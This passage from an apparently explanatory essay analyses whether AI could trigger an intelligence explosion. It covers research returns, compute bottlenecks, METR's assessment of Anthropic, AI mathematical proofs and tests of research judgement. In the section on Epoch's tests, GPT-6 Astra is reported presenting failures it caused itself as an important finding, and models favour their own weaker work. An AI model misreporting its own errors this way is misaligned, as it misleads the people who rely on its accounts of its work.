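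The number of computer chip researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled roughly 20 times, so the returns were about 5. This figure is rough, but it shows that ideas can get much harder to find even in a field where the returns are far above 1. If denser chips had themselves supplied researchers in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated. Bloom and colleagues' findings are good evidence that φ is below 1, but they do not show that λ + φ is below 1.

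Kremer's evidence doesn't settle the matter for AI either, because the feedback from technology to human population was stronger. In his basic model, population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. If labour has a two-thirds share in producing output and land has the rest, doubling the level of technology, A, supports eight times as many people. Research effort then grows with the cube of A, so progress accelerates if 3λ + φ is above 1. Even λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2 easily meet that condition. The condition is harder to meet for AI software if doubling its efficiency only doubles the number of copies.

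### Where intelligence enters

A more capable researcher may count as several ordinary ones. If each new AI researcher does the work of three old ones, S triples, just as it would with three times as many old ones, and with λ at 0.6 discoveries come about 1.9 times as fast. But ability could matter more if it keeps rising along with numbers. Suppose that each time A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and each one does twice as much. S then quadruples, and the case with 0.6 and 0.2 changes from slowing down to accelerating, because 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 is 1.4.

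More capable researchers might also duplicate less work. With λ at 0.6, ten researchers working in parallel make only about four times as many discoveries as one. A single researcher who works ten times as fast could make ten times as many, if nothing else causes delays, because each step can build on the last. Researchers who plan better or share their results could raise λ itself. If φ is 0.2, raising λ from 0.6 to just above 0.8 is enough for progress to accelerate. Better organisation, as well as better models, could contribute to that increase. Copies of one model may start at a disadvantage, since AI research agents tend to propose similar ideas.

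Finally, a better researcher might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation lets the number of researchers substitute for their quality. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

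One way to change the equation is to apply it only until A reaches a ceiling set by the ability of the best researchers. More copies would speed up progress toward the ceiling, but only better researchers could raise it. Tadepalli describes a similar "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which AI can pick apples up to a certain height. A million copies of a mediocre AI would quickly pick all the apples within reach but couldn't get any higher ones.

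A larger human population is likely to include more exceptional researchers. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* lists "finding new Einsteins" among the forces that could offset slowing growth, since poverty in China and India and barriers to women have kept many talented people out of research. Running more copies of an AI model doesn't add exceptional talent in this way, because every copy has the same weights.

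### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

Tadepalli divides research into tasks instead of setting a ceiling. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough.

If only AI's efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If AI could do half the tasks with unlimited computing power, total research would rise about sixfold if researchers can partly substitute one kind of work for another, but would only double if they can't. If only AI's capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

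Tadepalli estimated capability using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The measure is the time a skilled person needs for a task that AI has a 50% chance of completing. This task length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software accounts for a little under half of the increase in task length, and more computing power accounts for the rest.

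The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that accounted for uncertainty in the data, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

The model also counts doing the same task better as efficiency, so its results don't show that numbers matter more than intelligence. An AI far better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is how some forecasters expect one to happen. In the model, AI also never does all the research.

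### Can better software be enough?

Two papers from the research organisation Forethought made the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that once AI can do the research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled how far it might go and found that this depends mainly on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also argues, from preliminary evidence, that such an explosion is possible.

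Tadepalli compares several estimates of the returns to software research. They include one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by Epoch AI:

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
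| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates of the returns to research effort are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The estimated returns also depend heavily on how fast AI software is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of that rate from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times a year. If research effort triples each year, the returns could therefore be from about 0.4 to 2.1.

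The estimate also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides by the growth in laboratory staff, but laboratories also increased their computing power several times over. If the extra computing power produced some of the gains, dividing by staff growth alone can overstate the researchers' contribution, and running more AI researchers on the same chips would achieve less than the estimate implies.

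Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model helps research. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, with returns of 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

They then compared two Claude models that are 16 points apart, the older one from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if this were accurate, and AI had not helped at all in early 2025, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, since engineers' work is only part of research.

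But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If, for example, engineers' productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so their calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

An acceleration might also end quickly. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't. Making the first process 100 times cheaper would only about halve the total cost, and improving it further would save little more. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for the temporary acceleration that can result. They also think AI may improve faster at narrow tasks that are easy to check, such as speeding up a program, than at the broader skills most businesses need.

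### Running out of experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea will work until they have trained a model with it. Computing power for such experiments may therefore be a third bottleneck, besides intelligence and accumulated knowledge. How much it limits progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose a laboratory keeps its computing power fixed while AI multiplies the amount of thinking. In the standard formula that economists use for combining two inputs, with equal weight on each, research effort would rise as follows:

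| Increase in thinking | Poor substitute for experiments | In between | Good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

The columns correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1 and 2, where a higher number means one input can more easily replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the elasticity changes the condition for acceleration. If it is above 1, acceleration still requires λ + φ to be above 1. If it is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, only half of λ counts, so even in the case with both exponents at 0.6, the sum is 0.9, which is too low. If it is below 1, φ alone must be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number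 of human researchers could then have produced an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computers should buy much more computing power per employee. The four companies did, and the resulting estimate of the elasticity was 2.58.

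But as the largest models grow, experiments at nearly that scale need more computing power too. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all. Their analysis therefore allows a software explosion when it uses raw computing power, but almost rules one out when it counts near-frontier experiments.

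The data are too weak to choose between them. They include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. An error in the ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed the same, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

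Forethought's main reply is that better software also makes experiments cheaper. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training a new model takes months, but think there are ways around both problems. According to a LessWrong summary of their paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, past improvements in algorithms made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep speeding them up.

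More efficient software helps less if researchers always need to test ideas at nearly full scale. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten near-frontier experiments a year. Doubling the software's efficiency would allow 20 such experiments, but the laboratory would also use the improved software to train a more capable model. If experiments then have to be nearly as large as that model, the laboratory can still run only ten a year.

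Small experiments could solve this problem if their results carry over to large models. A laboratory that can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage does not change the condition for acceleration. But a growing advantage could change it, for example if each generation of AI researchers could predict the results for large models from smaller experiments than the previous generation needed.

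There is some evidence that small experiments can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues showing that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, once algorithms reach a certain level, improving them further doesn't help until the laboratory has more computing power for training. Past software progress would then be a poor guide to what software could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

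The supply of chips is fixed only in the short run, though. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which laboratories can spend on more computing power for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop could help sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not. It would be slower, because companies have to build chips and data centres, and a shortage of electricity or money, or local opposition, could hold it back.

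With a fixed amount of computing power, both intelligence and accumulated knowledge can help researchers learn more from their experiments. Researchers with better judgement reject more bad ideas without testing them, and a laboratory with good records avoids repeating experiments that have already failed. If half of a laboratory's experiments unknowingly repeated earlier ones, preventing the repeats would help as much as doubling its computing power for experiments, without any improvement in the model.

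## What limits AI research in late 2026?

Several measurements from 2026 bear on what limits AI research, but none compares intelligence with accumulated knowledge cleanly. Developers build each new model with methods, data and code from earlier research, so a better model is partly accumulated knowledge in another form, and the two can't be separated over several years. Over a few months, though, we can ask what a laboratory or a field would gain from a better model if its records, computers and ways of checking results stayed the same.

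### A faster pace at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit whose measure of task length Tadepalli used, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the estimate. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves. Anyone who follows only public releases can miss months of progress, because a company's staff may use a new model long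 before customers do.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Models and method | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

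*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence besides benchmarks, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

A single good idea can speed up progress without a lasting feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Such an acceleration might fade once developers have made full use of the idea. The scores of Anthropic's newest unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes it less likely that the acceleration was brief.

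METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

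The first researcher's account suggests that programming time had been a bottleneck. To remove it, models had to be good enough to write the code, but they didn't need better research ideas than the staff had. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration came mainly from people testing more of their own ideas.

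It is harder to say whether anything else is about to become the bottleneck. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The public therefore can't see the reasons for METR's conclusion about bottlenecks.

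METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on AI companies for access, and one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

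The assessment doesn't separate the effects of intelligence from those of accumulated knowledge. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic gained better models, more staff, more experience with agents and another year of research results. To find out how much the models contributed, the company would have to give some researchers the 2025 models while keeping everything else up to date.

### How much faster are the researchers?

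Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If only software progress has sped up, it must more than double for the overall pace to double. For example, if software and computing power each used to contribute half of the progress, software progress must triple.

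Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments are equally important and can partly replace each other, tripling research effort with the same computers takes nine times as much thinking. The table repeats this calculation for METR's other figures. The last column assumes thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

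| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Thinking needed, if it partly replaces experiments | Thinking needed, if it replaces them poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 9 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | Impossible |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | Impossible |

Cotra allows for a smaller contribution from AI and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises it to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. It is encouraging that this roughly agrees with Cotra's estimate, but staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

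Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates from the increase in code that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

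The last column of the table shows the case where experiments are the bottleneck because thinking is a poor substitute for them. In that case, no amount of AI help could have raised the overall pace above 1.5 times its earlier level. A true doubling, mostly due to AI, would therefore be evidence that a laboratory can do a lot to get around a shortage of computing power. That evidence would be weaker if the laboratory had more computing power for experiments, and it may have, because Anthropic may have given more of its computers to them and better software may have reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If the true figure is 1.4, it is consistent even with the pessimistic case in the last column.

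Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people. Her argument is weaker evidence about the role of accumulated knowledge, because researchers in such a bubble would also read and use other people's results ten times as fast.

### Why mathematics moved first

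AI has made its clearest discoveries in mathematics and the theory of computing. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995.

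Even for a billion numbers, the new exponent alone saves less than 2% of the steps. The result matters because computer scientists had built a theory on the assumption that no such improvement existed, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and most of what it needed was already known. Suppose we want one in every √D entries of a table with N rows and N columns, and each entry takes D steps to compute. Computing the wanted entries one by one takes N²√D steps. A method Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity Schönhage published in 1981, fills in the whole table in about N² steps. Claude's algorithm leaves out the steps of Coppersmith's method that are needed only for unwanted entries, which brings the total below N² when D is small enough.

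Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and the route problem into tables of this kind, mostly to argue that the tables must be hard. Once Claude had a faster method for the tables, the same proofs gave faster methods for the original problems.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading experts who knew the literature, had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. This makes the case that intelligence was the limit stronger than it was for CRISPR, where the right people may not have heard what microbiologists knew. But the result doesn't show whether Claude had a better idea than the two experts did or worked through many more possibilities. It also depended on more than 40 years of other people's work, so accumulated knowledge was necessary even though it was not what had been missing.

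The other result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in that estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

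Alpöge's contribution makes it hard to credit the proof to the model alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If it is correct, one person will have proved the same theorem at about the same time, and Claude will have shown less of an advantage over the best human thinking than the announcement suggested.

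Intelligence is more likely to be the limit in mathematics, because the other things research needs are unusually plentiful there. Mathematicians publish their arguments in full, and a new model has trained on much of what they wrote. An agent can also check a formal proof without a laboratory or a colleague, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. In biology, by contrast, after 950 agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in DNA databases, somebody still had to find out what it did.

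The speed of the change supports the same conclusion. Williams notes that OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly famous problem, a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, exactly six months before the Riemann proof. The mathematical literature cannot have changed much in six months, but the models did. Companies may also have used more computing power on such problems, so some of the gain could have come from longer searches. And the newer models were built on a great deal of accumulated AI research. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that better models helped solve the problems, but they don't show what made the models better.

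The accumulation of knowledge could become the limit again once a proof exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Many papers that assumed the theorem now rest on a proved result, and mathematicians can use the theorem right away, but they can't yet use the ideas behind it. Other agents may be able to work directly from the Lean code, in which case the delay would affect people more than AI.

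### Tasks that need judgement

Most research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on this kind of judgment with tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, including planning research, running a pilot experiment and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

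In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

A person still has to find and correct the faults in AI's work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. But models may become good enough to automate tasks one at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

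In November Epoch tested newer models. The best of them came closer to the standard, but none of the six models met it on any task, as Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

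That 17-point gap is a reason for caution about METR's estimate, which relies heavily on a version of the same index. If two models with equal scores can differ so much at real work, then when scores on the index improve twice as fast, ability at research could be improving considerably more or less than twice as fast.

The models made their worst mistakes despite having the information to avoid them. Fable 5.1 had examples of good graphics, and GPT-6 Astra could have seen that its own settings caused the empty answers. These look like failures of individual ability, but the models also started each task without the memory of past feedback that an employee would have. Epoch could distinguish the two explanations by showing a model its graded attempts at earlier tasks and testing whether it did better on new ones.

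### Good at finding answers, poor at choosing questions

Two studies from August 2026 show how much AI research depends on having a measure of success. Both concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten failures in small open models, such as deception and flattering users. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

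All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models without that feedback. The models chose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

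*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse at this task. But it gives no sign that they have improved at it as they have at mathematics and programming. The experts' labels are opinions about proposals, and some may turn out to be wrong.

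Poor judgement does more harm as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals and picks one by a knockout of paired comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time in every comparison, the best proposal has a 22% chance of winning all three rounds. With a judge who is right 77% of the time, the chance is 46%. With 1,024 proposals and ten rounds, the chance falls to 0.6% for the first judge and 7% for the second. The first judge is still better than a random draw, but the laboratory would waste most of its agents' ideas.

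Neither individual intelligence nor accumulated knowledge explains the contrast between the studies well. The automated researchers had enough ability to beat experienced people, and there is no reason to think that they lacked written knowledge. They also had quick feedback, which the models in *TASTE* did not. People may acquire their judgement by watching which projects succeed over many years, which would make it accumulated knowledge that they rarely write down. A more capable model might instead work out the likely result of a proposal from first principles. Neither study tested whether this kind of knowledge or greater capability would help more.

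### Hypotheses waiting for tests

Scientists outside AI laboratories already face limits at later stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 21% more work if they used the saved hours as productively as the rest.

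About 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. These figures reflect scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organisations sell or develop AI, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate a backlog.

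A growing backlog means only that hypotheses arrive faster than they are tested. If a biologist used to think of ten promising ideas a year and test eight, and now thinks of twenty and tests ten, research has sped up by a quarter, but the backlog grows by ten ideas a year instead of two. More ideas of the same quality would not speed up research any further. A faster laboratory would help, and so would better judgement about which ten ideas to test.

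The survey therefore suggests that experiments are the bottleneck for many scientists. It does not show whether more intelligent systems or a shared record of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish, would help more. AI laboratories have an advantage because many of their experiments are programs that run in hours. But the Anthropic researcher who now tries far more ideas also needs more computing power to test them.

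### What forecasters make of it

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

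Cotra thinks the pace could increase even faster. If AI that speeds up research soon produces AI that speeds it up more, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it holds only if nothing else that research needs becomes scarce first.

Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. This slower forecast is consistent with Erdil and colleagues' estimate, based on computer chess, that the returns to research are too low for software to keep accelerating its own progress.

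The forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events, since an AI could match the best researchers years before companies had automated every job. The rest of the disagreement is about how much of AI research resembles mathematics in having results that can be checked quickly. When someone speeds up a program, a computer can measure the improvement in minutes. But finding out which new kind of model to train at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's computers. Williams similarly suggests that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.
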